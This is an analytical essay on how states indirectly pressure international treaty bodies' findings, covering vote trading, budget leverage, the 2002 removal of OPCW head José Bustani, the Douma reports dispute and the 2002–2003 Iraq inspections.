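# Indirect state pressure on the findings of international treaty bodies

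## How international bodies reach findings, and how states can press them

States create international organisations, courts and expert committees to apply treaties, check whether members comply and rule on disputes. A state that expects an unwelcome conclusion can contest the evidence or try to influence the people who will decide. A small and unusually frank example comes from the International Whaling Commission, where member states vote on the rules for whaling and Japan leads the pro-whaling camp. In July 2001 the prime minister of Antigua told reporters that he saw no reason not to support Japan as long as whales were not endangered, "and the quid pro quo is that they will give us some assistance". Lockwood (2013), in *International Vote Buying*, quotes him and notes that Japan has long denied buying votes.

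A treaty body is an organisation, court or committee that a treaty sets up. Its findings are its formal conclusions on facts or compliance, such as an inspection report, a court ruling or a vote that a state has broken its obligations. Indirect pressure is an attempt, successful or not, to change a finding through the interests of the body, its staff or its member states rather than through evidence or legal argument. One common form is issue linkage, in which a state makes a benefit or penalty in one field depend on another government's conduct in a different field, for example by offering aid in return for a whaling vote. Whaling votes set policy rather than reach findings, but issue linkage works the same way when members vote on whether a state has cheated. An AI verification body, a proposed organisation that would check whether states keep an agreement limiting AI development, would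 have to reach its findings under the same kind of pressure.

### The four stages of a finding

Findlay (2020), in *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, describes how the bodies that verify treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests divide the work between officials and governments. A secretariat of permanent international staff, led by a director-general or equivalent, runs the monitoring and analyses the results. A council, board or conference of member states then judges whether a state has broken the treaty. A finding therefore passes through four stages: collection of evidence, assessment by the secretariat, decision by the member states (or, in a court, by judges), and publication with its consequences. At each stage, states control something the body needs.

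Inspectors have wide formal rights, but they can collect evidence only where states let them in. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) applies the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The inspected state may still propose less than full access, and it may shield sensitive installations unrelated to the treaty. Because the drafters could not compel cooperation, they required the inspectors' final report to assess how much access and help the state gave. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, can ask for a special inspection beyond its routine visits. Findlay knows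 of two cases, one in Romania, which invited the inspectors, and one in North Korea, which refused them.

States also supply or hold back intelligence. Some can check a rival's compliance through national technical means, which include their own satellites, signals interception and other intelligence. Article VIII of the IAEA Statute leaves each member to judge what information would be helpful to the Agency, so a government can hand over what incriminates a rival and withhold what would clear it. Tariq Rauf, formerly the IAEA's head of verification and security policy coordination, told Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that the supplying state usually asks the Agency not to show the material to the accused state and often insists on anonymity. He said the Agency has no independent way to verify such material. In his view it can justify a question, but the Agency needs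 other evidence before it goes further. He blames the practice for politicising inspections. The interview was published by a Russian think tank on whose advisory board he sits. Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, describes a similar hazard in the special commission that the Security Council set up, without a treaty of its own, to disarm Iraq in the 1990s. The Council disbanded it early because the inspectors seemed too close to Western intelligence agencies.

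Once the secretariat has the evidence, its officials judge among themselves how seriously to take incriminating data and whether to alert their head and, through the head, the member states. Findlay considers the choice of what evidence to use, and when, potentially the most fraught a secretariat makes. Successful pressure at this stage is probably the hardest to detect, since the result may be a milder draft or no report at all.

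States influence a secretariat mainly through money and posts. Members are legally required to pay assessed contributions, their shares of the budget, but at both the OPCW and the IAEA a member that doesn't pay keeps its vote until it owes two years' dues. Rauf puts the American share of the IAEA's regular budget at about 25 per cent, plus significant voluntary contributions. A donor can stop voluntary contributions without breaking any rule.

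The OPCW's director-general serves four years and may win one further term, so a first-term head has reappointment to consider. The IAEA's Board of Governors appoints the Director General with the approval of all members, and the Statute places the Director General under the Board's control. Much of the resulting influence is ordinary politics. Findlay supposes that Yukiya Amano, a former head of the IAEA, gave high priority to developing countries' wishes, including cancer treatment, partly to secure his re-election. Displeasing a major power is more dangerous. Findlay thinks no secretariat can risk losing such a state's confidence completely, citing the OPCW director-general whom members removed in 2002.

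At both the IAEA and the OPCW, inspectors report to bodies of government delegates, who make the decisions. IAEA inspectors must report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to remedy it and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. At the OPCW, the Executive Council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether there has been any non-compliance. Findlay likens the delegates' task to impeachment, in which "the language is judicial but the proceedings are political". A state that wants a particular result can offer the other voters trade, aid, arms or investment, or threaten to withdraw them. In 2005 India, usually lenient towards Iran, unexpectedly voted against it at the IAEA while seeking a nuclear agreement with the United States. Indian analysts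 linked the two at the time.

Judges are harder to approach in this way. Lockwood observes that the law and the facts constrain how they vote, and that in most systems they must give reasons. A state that wants to influence a ruling indirectly has to work through the court's budget, the judges' personal interests or the selection of judges. Eldar's *Vote-Trading in International Institutions* (2008) reports evidence that countries trade votes on matters including the election of judges.

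A published finding can have serious consequences for the accused state. The OPCW's director-general sends the inspectors' report to every member, along with the accused state's assessment. The state may lose rights within the organisation, and a grave case can go to the Security Council. Only the Council can impose legally binding sanctions, and each of its five permanent members has a veto. Other governments may also act on their own. Rauf notes that Iran was attacked less than two weeks after an IAEA report of 31 May 2025. He rejects the inference that the report was the basis for the attack but expects observers to draw it.

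A state that cannot stop a finding from being published can punish the officials responsible by freezing their assets or refusing them entry, as the United States has done with officials of the International Criminal Court. Such sanctions may come too late to change the finding that prompted them, but they could influence later cases, because the same officials, and colleagues who saw them punished, go on to work on them.

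### What the law protects

The standard legal protection for international staff is Article 100 of the United Nations Charter. It bars the Secretary-General and the staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government or other outside authority. Each member state also undertakes to respect the "exclusively international character" of their responsibilities and "not to seek to influence them in the discharge of their responsibilities". Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains both duties in nearly the same words, in paragraphs 46 and 47, and explicitly includes inspectors. Article VII of the IAEA Statute applies both duties to the Director General and the staff of the agency. The Director General also swears a published oath not to seek or accept instructions from any government.

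These clauses plainly forbid a foreign ministry from telling an inspector what to write. They do much less to limit other ways of influencing a finding, because they protect staff but not the voting delegates, who are supposed to take instructions from their governments. If one government promises another a loan in return for its vote, it has not instructed or influenced any official.

The clauses still leave staff answerable to the member states acting together. Under the Convention, OPCW officials answer to the conference of members and the Executive Council, and the IAEA's Director General works under the Board. A state that can gather enough votes can therefore have a programme cut or a director-general replaced through a formally proper decision, and describe it as management. On any natural reading, a private threat to remove a director-general over one report breaks the promise not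 to influence staff, but a vote of no confidence that cites poor administration is much harder to fault, even when the same state is behind both. Enforcement also depends on governments. The IAEA's members can suspend a state that persistently violates the Statute, but only by a two-thirds majority and on the Board's recommendation.

Lockwood looked for a general rule of international law that would stop states from buying or selling votes and found none. Neither the UN Charter nor the rules of procedure of the Security Council and the General Assembly address the subject. The UN's anti-corruption convention deals with individuals who enrich themselves, so it does not cover a payment into a state's treasury. The duty of good faith does not prohibit the practice either, because the International Court of Justice held in 1988 that good faith creates no obligation where none already exists.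 Lawyers might try the doctrine of abuse of rights, under which a state may not injure another state by using a right for a purpose it was not meant to serve. They would first have to establish what a vote is for, and when Lockwood wrote, no prominent international court had heard such a case.

The nearest text is the General Assembly's 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration, in which the United Nations recalled the duty of states to refrain from economic and political coercion against one another's political independence. Lockwood replies that the Declaration does not bind states or mention vote buying, and she doubts that buying a vote amounts to coercion. Her doubt carries less weight when a state uses threats, because threatening a small economy with tariffs unless it changes its vote comes closer to the Declaration's wording than offering to build a harbour. In 2001 the Whaling Commission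 adopted its own resolution affirming that members should take part free of undue interference or coercion, but Lockwood saw no sign that it affected the voting.

Scholars disagree about whether vote-trading between states needs a remedy. Eldar examined the practice in the Security Council, the General Assembly, the World Trade Organization and the Whaling Commission. He found only equivocal evidence of harm and, in several cases, important benefits, and concluded that the evidence does not support measures against it. One argument for tolerating vote-trading is that it lets governments express how much they care about an issue. A government that is indifferent can give way to one that is not, in return for something it values more. Lockwood objects that Eldar measures only the welfare that the outcomes produce, and leaves out fairness and the integrity of the system. Domestic bribery law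 cannot settle the disagreement, since Burke-White (2013, *HILJ Symposium*) and Lockwood both accept that the analogy between domestic voters and states is imperfect.

The defence of bargaining looks much weaker when the vote concerns a fact. Whether a factory produced nerve agent does not depend on how strongly governments feel about it, so trading votes cannot make the answer more accurate. One can accept Eldar's conclusion about whaling rules or trade terms and still think that nobody should buy a vote on whether a state kept its treaty commitments.

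### Pressure, persuasion and reform

Treaty bodies are designed to let an accused state lobby them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state has both the right and the obligation to try to show that it is complying, and it may take part in the Council's review of the inspection report. Delegations also meet directors-general and their officials, formally and informally. Findlay treats those meetings as legitimate, although large delegations with technical expertise have an advantage. An ambassador who argues that inspectors contaminated a sample is trying to persuade them. If she adds that her government is reconsidering its contribution to the budget, she is applying pressure, even if the sample really was contaminated.

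Outsiders can mistake honest disagreement over evidence for pressure. In Rauf's account of IAEA Board meetings, Western states concentrate on the areas where Iran fails to cooperate and say little about the rest, while Russia and China do the reverse. Findlay recalls that Iraq thought Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, was too hard on it, while the United States thought he was too soft. Such criticism may be unfair, and several governments may coordinate it, but it becomes indirect pressure only when someone attaches a benefit or penalty to it.

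Reform is the hardest to distinguish from indirect pressure, because reformers also cut budgets, change rules and replace directors-general. Member states pay for these bodies and are entitled to check that secretariats keep within their mandates. Some bodies are badly run, and the members themselves may be at fault. Findlay partly blames the OPCW's financial crisis, only four years after the organisation's creation, on an Executive Council that tried to micromanage the secretariat.

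The history of a complaint is usually the best guide to why a state is making it. A complaint about management carries more weight if it predates the disputed finding, concerns more than that one case, and goes through the ordinary audit and budget procedures. It also carries more weight if the state keeps pressing it after the finding has gone the state's way. Motives may be mixed, because a government looking for a reason to punish an organisation can find a real fault in it.

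### A test for alleged cases

Because so much of this happens in private, an allegation of indirect pressure needs answers to five questions.

1. What did a state threaten or offer? A named tariff, loan, post or budget cut can be checked against later events, which a general warning about relations cannot.
2. Who made the threat or offer, and to whom? A minister commits a government in a way that a legislator or a commentator does not.
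3. What is the evidence? Documents and on-the-record statements from the state applying the pressure are strongest. Testimony from the target comes next, then unnamed officials. Timing alone is weakest.
4. Did the finding change? An answer requires something to compare it with, such as an earlier draft, an earlier vote or a timetable that the body had already announced.
5. What else could explain the change? New evidence, an election at home or an old alliance may account for it without any threat or offer.

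Timing is weak evidence of pressure because governments deal with one another on many subjects at once. In early 2003, the United States wanted Security Council votes for a resolution on Iraq. Angola held a seat on the Council and was seeking help to rebuild after its civil war. Its ambassador, whom Lockwood quotes, said that nobody was linking the two, "but it is all happening at the same time". The White House denied it was offering anything in exchange for votes.

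Antigua's serving prime minister described the bargain on the record, which is good evidence that it existed, though Japan denies the practice. There is little evidence that the bargain had any effect. The prime minister also gave a substantive reason for his position, that the whales were not endangered, and he might have supported Japan without any aid. His remark is not enough to show that Antigua changed its vote, much less that the Commission reached a different decision because of it.

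## The chemical weapons inspectorate: the removal of its head in 2002 and the Douma dispute

In April 2002 the members of the OPCW dismissed its first Director-General, José Bustani, at the urging of the United States, which paid 22 per cent of the budget. His case is much better documented than Antigua's whaling votes, because the record includes vote counts, a tribunal's judgment and interviews with American officials who took part. In 2018 the OPCW investigated a suspected chemical attack at Douma, near Damascus, and two of its inspectors later accused it of suppressing evidence. Much less evidence supports the claim that foreign governments were behind the alleged suppression.

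### The campaign against Bustani

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, took office in May 1997 for four years. In May 2000, a year early, the members renewed his term by acclamation until May 2005. The United States supported him, and in 2001 Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote to praise his leadership. The OPCW later argued, in pleadings summarised in the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, that some members already had doubts about his management and accepted the renewal only because there was no other candidate.

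Relations with Washington worsened during 2001. Bustani says that John Bolton, the under secretary of state who ran American arms control policy, telephoned him that June in "a menacing tone". He also says Bolton wanted him to overlook some inspection results from American sites and hire certain Americans, and that he refused. If this is accurate, Bolton broke the Convention's rule against influencing staff, but the allegation rests on Bustani's word. Bolton declined to comment for a 2005 Associated Press report on the affair, which the Sun Journal carried.

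The American effort to remove Bustani began in late January 2002, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002). The United States, together with Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, first approached Brazil privately to secure his departure. On 28 February the American representative to the OPCW gave Bustani his government's criticisms and asked him to resign. In early March the State Department circulated a paper listing about 30 complaints. Bolton then went to The Hague to ask Bustani in person to resign. Bolton says he offered "a gracious and dignified exit", while Bustani remembers an ultimatum with a 24-hour deadline.

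When Bustani refused, the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council in March. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion failed because the Council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members, which meant 28 of 41 votes (Stanič 2004, *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*). A State Department spokesman nevertheless said the vote showed that Bustani could no longer lead. The United States then got a third of the OPCW's members to support a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a seat.

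Unlike the Council, the Conference needs only two-thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count as votes. Of the 145 members, 113 sent delegations, and 15 of those had no vote because they owed too much in dues. On 22 April the motion passed by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Many European governments and India voted for it, while Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against. The 48 votes came from a third of the membership. Under the Council's rule, which requires two-thirds of all members, the Americans would have needed 97. The move to the Conference therefore made abstention much less useful to Bustani, although 18 of the abstaining states could have saved him by voting no.

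### The threat to the budget

Several accounts say that the United States used its dues as leverage to win the vote. An OPCW official told Brugger in 2002 of "implicit threats" to withhold the rest of that year's payment if Bustani stayed. The Associated Press reported in 2005 that the American delegation had suggested as much. The fullest version, the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq* (October 2013), cites unnamed diplomats who said that the Americans had threatened to cut off funding and warned that Japan and others would follow. The threat is more explicit in the later accounts, and none of them attributes it to a named American official. But the accounts agree that the Americans threatened to withhold money, and delegates were discussing that risk before they voted.

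Bustani told the special session that the American contribution for 2002 was 12 million euros and that six million had already arrived, in a speech printed in the Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21* (2002). The remaining six million, the money immediately at risk, was about 11 per cent of the year's budget. He asked whether that was too high a price for independence. But the OPCW had hardly any reserves, according to Rigg in *The evisceration of a disarmament body*, and the United States and Japan together paid almost half of its costs. A delegate who feared a longer boycott by both countries had reason to think that the organisation might collapse.

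After the vote, an American official indicated that the United States would speed up payment of what it still owed. This is the clearest evidence from the American side linking the money to the result, but it is not conclusive, since a donor that really believed an organisation was badly run might also pay more readily under new management. It is also unclear how many votes the dues changed. Bustani told Saxena in 2013 that the United States had pressed India to vote against him, and recalled the British ambassador saying he had instructions from London to vote with the Americans. Neither recollection shows that a government changed its vote because of the budget.

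Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had offered to pay other members' arrears in return for their support. A State Department official said there was "absolutely nothing" to the allegation. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002), some states reportedly paid their arrears in the last days or hours before the session and so recovered their votes. Nobody has shown that the money came from the United States.

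### Mismanagement or Iraq

American officials accused Bustani of mismanaging the OPCW's finances, demoralising his staff and treating the Executive Council with contempt. They pointed out that the organisation could carry out only 55 per cent of the inspections planned for 2002. They also alleged that he had threatened punitive inspections in five states that had complained to him about finance and verification. One official told Brugger that Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy, John Gee, was "the straw that broke the camel's back". Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation, told the special session that management problems had come up at almost all of the Council's 28 meetings.

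Some of the American complaints had support from outside the American government. Findlay, who then ran a verification research centre in London, wrote that the American campaign was "ham fisted" but that the OPCW's management and transparency needed much improvement. Bustani blamed chronic underfunding. Douglas Scott, who headed a Canadian group that monitored disarmament treaties, estimated that about a quarter of the complaints stemmed from an inadequate budget, for which he mainly blamed the United States. He found no legal grounds for dismissal among them.

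The United States did not have its charges tested independently. Bustani told delegates that the external auditor had cleared the 2001 accounts and that his offer of a full inquiry into his own conduct had been turned down. Gee, the deputy he had tried to remove, ran the organisation after the vote, and his account also weakens the case that Bustani had caused the financial crisis. *New OPCW Head Appointed* (Gordon, 2002) quotes Gee in August describing the finances as still "precarious". He cited poor forecasts of inspection costs and late payments by the four states that had declared chemical weapons, including the United States.

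Bustani attributes his removal to the prospect of inspections in Iraq. In his account, Iraq and Libya indicated in late 2001 that they wanted to join the Convention. A new member has to declare its stockpiles and admit inspectors, and the OPCW was planning a visit to Iraq for late January 2002. His experts believed that Iraq's chemical weapons no longer existed. He argues that an inspection that found none would have removed the American justification for an invasion.

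The timing is consistent with Iraq being a motive, since the campaign against Bustani began in the same month as the planned visit. The State Department's own paper is better evidence. In it, the department complained that Bustani was seeking an "inappropriate role" in Iraq, which it regarded as a matter for the Security Council. Iraq was therefore one of the Americans' stated grievances, but how much it mattered and why are still disputed.

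The most useful witness is Avis Bohlen, a career diplomat who was Bolton's deputy in 2002 and shared some of the objections to Bustani. She told the Associated Press that removing him was not Bolton's idea, but that Bolton "leaped on it enthusiastically" and ran the whole campaign. She called Bustani's Iraq initiative the "coup de grace" and said, "It was that that made Bolton decide he had to go". Ralph Earle, another American arms control official, recalled that he and colleagues in Bolton's bureau had been unhappy with Bustani's management and his habit of acting alone. Both thought that recruiting new members, including Iraq, was part of Bustani's job, but that he should have consulted Washington.

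Their testimony suggests that the complaints about management were sincere and that the issue of Iraq turned them into a campaign to remove Bustani. It does not show that Bolton feared an inspection would find nothing, a claim that comes from people who inferred his motive. Bob Rigg, a former aide to Bustani, thinks the Americans could not rely on the OPCW "to come up with the findings the U.S. wanted". Celso Lafer, then Brazil's foreign minister, believes the United States wanted freedom to act without multilateral constraints. Heinrich Reimann, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the special session, said many delegates believed the United States did not want outside meddling over Iraq, but he himself said only, "That could be the case."

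Bolton insists that Bustani was incompetent and ridicules the Iraq explanation. In 2013 he wrongly said that Bustani had thought of it only "after we invaded". Disarmament Diplomacy's chronology quotes a State Department official rebutting the claim in March 2002, a year before the invasion. Bustani also overstates his case. He told Saxena that if the inspections had gone ahead "there would be no war", yet UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and the invasion followed.

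### Judgment 2232

On 19 July 2002 Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a court in Geneva that hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW replied that the Tribunal had no jurisdiction, because a director-general was not a staff member and because the Conference had taken a political decision. The judges rejected both arguments. They regarded the director-general as the secretariat's foremost official, and held that ending an international civil servant's term early is an administrative decision "even if it is based on political considerations". They also excused him from appealing within the OPCW first, because the appeal would have gone to a body set up under his own authority and his successor would have made the final decision.

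The judges ruled against Bustani on some points, finding that the members had convened the special session correctly and that the Conference had broad powers. But they objected to the reasons the Conference gave for removing him, which they called "extremely vague". They were willing to assume that the majority agreed with American officials' specific accusations, but the decision itself cited only a "lack of confidence" that put the organisation in jeopardy.

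The judges then explained that reasons for dismissal matter because a fixed term helps protect the independence of an organisation's head. If members could end the term at their "unfettered discretion", officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change", contrary to the Convention's provisions barring states from influencing staff. The judges accepted that members might exceptionally dismiss a director-general for grave misconduct, but only after the accused had been able to present a defence to an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the charges before the Conference, which was not independent or impartial.

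On 16 July 2003 the Tribunal set the dismissal aside. It ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani's salary up to May 2005, less any sums already paid on his departure, plus 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 euros in costs. He had asked for a million euros for moral injury and meant to give it to the OPCW's technical assistance programme for developing countries.

The ruling only partly supports the claim that the United States bullied the OPCW, though it is often cited as proof. The judges wrote that the Conference had "felt bound" to act at the "insistent request" of the United States. Because they had already found the dismissal unlawful on other grounds, they did not examine Bustani's argument that the Conference misused its authority by yielding to an American threat to withhold contributions. They also made no finding on Iraq.

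The Tribunal ruled too late to undo the political result. OPCW members had chosen a successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, six days after Bustani filed his complaint, and Bustani did not ask for his job back. Nearly 15 months passed between the vote and the judgment, and the invasion of Iraq took place during that time. The Tribunal could award damages against the OPCW but not against the United States, which was not a party to the case. The OPCW paid the compensation from its budget, which every member funds, including the seven that had voted to keep Bustani.

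The dismissal's effect on the OPCW's findings is harder to establish. No report was pending that the campaign could have changed. Rigg, who resigned in protest, calls Pfirter compliant and says that the organisation lost its capacity to act independently. He complains that it went on to inspect low-risk plants in developing countries too often and high-risk plants in rich countries too little, but he does not identify a finding that changed as a result. The case shows that a major contributor could lead a campaign to remove the head of an inspectorate by formal vote, and succeed, with few consequences for itself. Later directors-general could infer that they too might be removed, but the effect of that on any particular report would be very difficult to detect.

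### The Douma reports and the inspectors who disputed them

On 7 April 2018, during a Syrian government offensive, dozens of people died in an apartment building in rebel-held Douma. The United States, Britain and France blamed a Syrian chemical attack and bombed Syria that month. Syria and its ally Russia suggested that rebels had staged the scene. Four permanent members of the Security Council had therefore taken public positions before the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission reported. The mission had authority to determine whether a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it. It published an interim report in July 2018. Its final report, in March 2019, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used as a weapon.

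Ian Henderson, an inspector who had helped the mission from the OPCW's command post in Damascus, studied two gas cylinders found in the buildings. He judged it more likely that people had placed them by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. His assessment leaked in May 2019. Brendan Whelan, a chemist and the main drafter of the interim report, had already complained to the Director-General, Fernando Arias, that the final report left out important evidence. Members of the mission had consulted German military toxicologists in June 2018. *'Highly Protected'* (Maté, 2026), by a journalist who has long championed the dissenters, reports that the toxicologists ruled out chlorine as the cause of death because the victims seemed to have collapsed at once in the middle of the rooms and foamed heavily at the mouth. The final report did not mention the consultation.

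The allegation of state influence is less specific than the allegation of suppression. Whelan (2026) believes that a "tiny element" of the OPCW has been "coopted to serve the interests of powerful external actors". His most concrete point is that Arias's chief of cabinet, who controlled access to Arias when Whelan tried to raise his concerns in April 2019, had represented France at the OPCW when France joined the air strikes. That was a conflict of interest, and someone else should have handled the complaint. But the events Whelan describes took place after the final report was published, and his account does not identify a government that threatened or rewarded anyone to change the report.

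### What the OPCW answered

In July 2019, Arias ordered an investigation into the leaks. His deputy, Odette Melono, led it with two outside investigators, as she told member states in her *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* (2020). They interviewed 29 people. Their conclusions appear in the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which calls Henderson "Inspector A" and Whelan "Inspector B".

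The investigators concluded that Henderson had never been a member of the Fact-Finding Mission and had played a minor supporting role. He had engaged university professors to help him, against his instructions, and had given them a USB drive containing highly protected material. Whelan belonged to the mission but never left the command post, because he lacked the training for field deployment. He had raised concerns about the draft interim report but then agreed in writing to the published version. He left the OPCW in August 2018, and the mission did most of its analysis over the next seven months. The investigators found that both men had broken confidentiality rules but could not establish who leaked Henderson's assessment. Both had refused to cooperate with the inquiry.

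If that chronology is right, the final report may have differed from Whelan's draft simply because the mission gathered more evidence after the draft was written. The draft had left several questions open, including whether the deaths had anything to do with chemicals. SABC News reported in 2019 that Arias had excluded Henderson's paper because it "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the mission's remit. Neither explanation accounts for leaving out the toxicologists' opinion, which concerned the cause of death. The inquiry was about confidentiality and did not look into political influence.

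Whelan challenged his punishment before the ILO Tribunal, which had ruled for Bustani two decades earlier, and won in late 2025. The judges found that the OPCW had denied him due process and awarded him 20,000 euros. His supporters called this vindication. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026), which is sharply critical of them, correctly replies that the ruling was about disciplinary procedure, not what happened at Douma. But while arguing that Whelan had mishandled secrets, the OPCW made an important admission, confirming that the information from the toxicology experts "was not included in the Final Report". It is still not known why the secretariat left it out, and the admission contains nothing about a request from a government.

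The OPCW gave its fullest answer on the facts in January 2023, in a report by its Investigation and Identification Team. The secretariat had set up the team after members decided in June 2018 to let it identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The report, OPCW (2023), concludes that there are reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter dropped the two cylinders and that chlorine from one of them killed 43 people, whom the team had identified by name. The team drew on 66 witness statements, data from 70 samples, gas dispersion models and test drops of cylinders. It also examined the theories that the attack was staged and other ways the cylinders could have reached the buildings.

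This is much more evidence than either dissenter had, and it makes the case for a chlorine attack considerably stronger. But it has limits, since Syria refused the team access to the sites and the team belonged to the secretariat whose earlier work was in dispute. According to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* (2023), Arias said that the evidence "refuted all other alleged scenarios". The team's own summary is more cautious about those scenarios, stating that it had been "unable to obtain any concrete information supporting them". The team also consulted a toxicologist, who found the symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that this expert assessed only selected witness accounts, and that the team never dealt with the foaming or the German opinion. The simplest way to answer him would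 have been to reply directly to the German toxicologists.

### How governments used the dispute

In January 2020 Russia used an informal meeting of Security Council members to air the dissenters' case. Henderson told the meeting that by July 2018 the mission's members had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had taken place. The summary that the United Nations (2020) circulated also records him saying that he held the OPCW in the highest regard and wanted science and engineering to settle the question. Al-Bab notes that a Russian letter of April 2019 made very similar points about the cylinders before Henderson's assessment leaked, which suggests, but does not prove, that Moscow had already seen it.

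Russia and Syria also called the attribution team illegal and refused to cooperate with it, according to the Lincoln Daily News' *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack* (2023). Syria kept the investigators away from the sites and could then reject conclusions they had reached without a visit. Much of this was argument over evidence and legal authority rather than indirect pressure, though it may have made the OPCW's staff more defensive towards colleagues who disagreed.

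Western governments had an obvious interest in a finding that supported their air strikes, and they welcomed the 2023 report as independent and unbiased. The UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2023) records that in February France's ambassador defended the team's "clear and legitimate mandate" and asked for one of its members to explain the technical findings. This praise is not evidence that these governments shaped the report. But three of them had used force before the OPCW reached a conclusion, and a contrary finding would have embarrassed them badly. The secretariat therefore had a strong reason to publish the toxicologists' opinion and explain why it disagreed.

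More evidence about the attack itself may appear. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities have let OPCW teams in. Al-Bab reports that by May 2026 the teams had visited more than 20 suspected chemical weapons sites and received over 50,000 pages of documents. Syrian military records might show who ordered a helicopter over Douma and what it carried. They are unlikely to show why officials in The Hague left out the German opinion, or whether any government asked them to.

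## The weapons inspectors in Iraq, 2002–2003

In early 2003 the United States maintained that Iraq still had banned weapons, and it left little doubt that it wanted international inspectors to confirm this. A report doing so would have helped it win Security Council support for an invasion. American officials disparaged the inspectors' work, and American intelligence spied on the governments that would vote, but the inspectors never confirmed the American claim.

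Two bodies carried out the inspections. The IAEA, under its Egyptian Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for a nuclear weapons programme. The United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA until 1997, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA was established by treaty, but the Security Council created UNMOVIC by resolution in December 1999. Blix therefore answered to the same governments that were arguing over whether to go to war, and some of them also provided him with aircraft and intelligence.

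### UNSCOM and American espionage

UNMOVIC replaced the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which had inspected Iraq from 1991 to 1998. National governments had lent and paid nearly all of UNSCOM's staff, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*. Some of the inspectors were spies, as Iraq had complained for years.

The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that the United States had used UNSCOM as cover for spying on Iraq's military (Gellman 1999). In 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending pictures from cameras at distant weapons sites to Baghdad by radio. The American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in them to pick up Iraqi military communications. Most of these communications had nothing to do with banned weapons. Officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspection but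 thought Iraq was unlikely to find out. The CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy head, Charles Duelfer, about the operation but hid it from his superiors.

Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the stations apart. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny it, and a White House spokesman told CBS News (*Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*) that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM. But the US government had already confirmed a separate eavesdropping operation, known to UNSCOM's leaders, that targeted Iraq's efforts to hide weapons. According to press reports summarised by the Arms Control Association, this operation also helped American forces choose targets for the December 1998 bombing of Iraq.

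A UN panel then recommended that the UN employ the inspectors itself wherever possible, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reported in 1999. The panel also wanted intelligence to flow "one-way only", as quoted by Britain's Iraq Inquiry, so that governments could inform the inspectors but would learn nothing secret in return. UNMOVIC adopted both rules, which made it much harder for a government to use the inspectors as spies, but governments could still choose what to tell them.

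### What the inspectors reported

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, after a four-year gap. In the first major report to the Council, *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, Blix (2003) said that "Iraq appears not to have come to a genuine acceptance" of disarmament. Iraq had opened every site, all but one of them promptly, but had not explained what happened to its old weapons. One Iraqi air force document implied that 6,500 chemical bombs, holding about 1,000 tonnes of agent, were missing from the official accounts. Blix also saw strong signs that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Seems Unwilling to Give Up Weapons, U.N. Inspector Says* observed that the report supported Washington's case.

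On 5 February Secretary of State Colin Powell presented American intelligence to the Council. Blix replied nine days later in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003). After more than 400 inspections, his teams had found no banned chemical or biological weapons, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. He warned members against concluding that unaccounted-for weapons existed, but did not rule it out. He also disputed Powell's claim, based on American analysts' reading of two satellite images, that Iraq had cleared a munitions depot before an inspection. Blix said the images were taken several weeks apart and might equally show routine movements. He reported that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres and was therefore illegal.

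By 7 March Iraq had destroyed 34 of these missiles under supervision. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003), Blix told members that Iraqi cooperation had accelerated since late January but could not be called "immediate", which the Council had demanded. He said he needed months to resolve the main outstanding questions.

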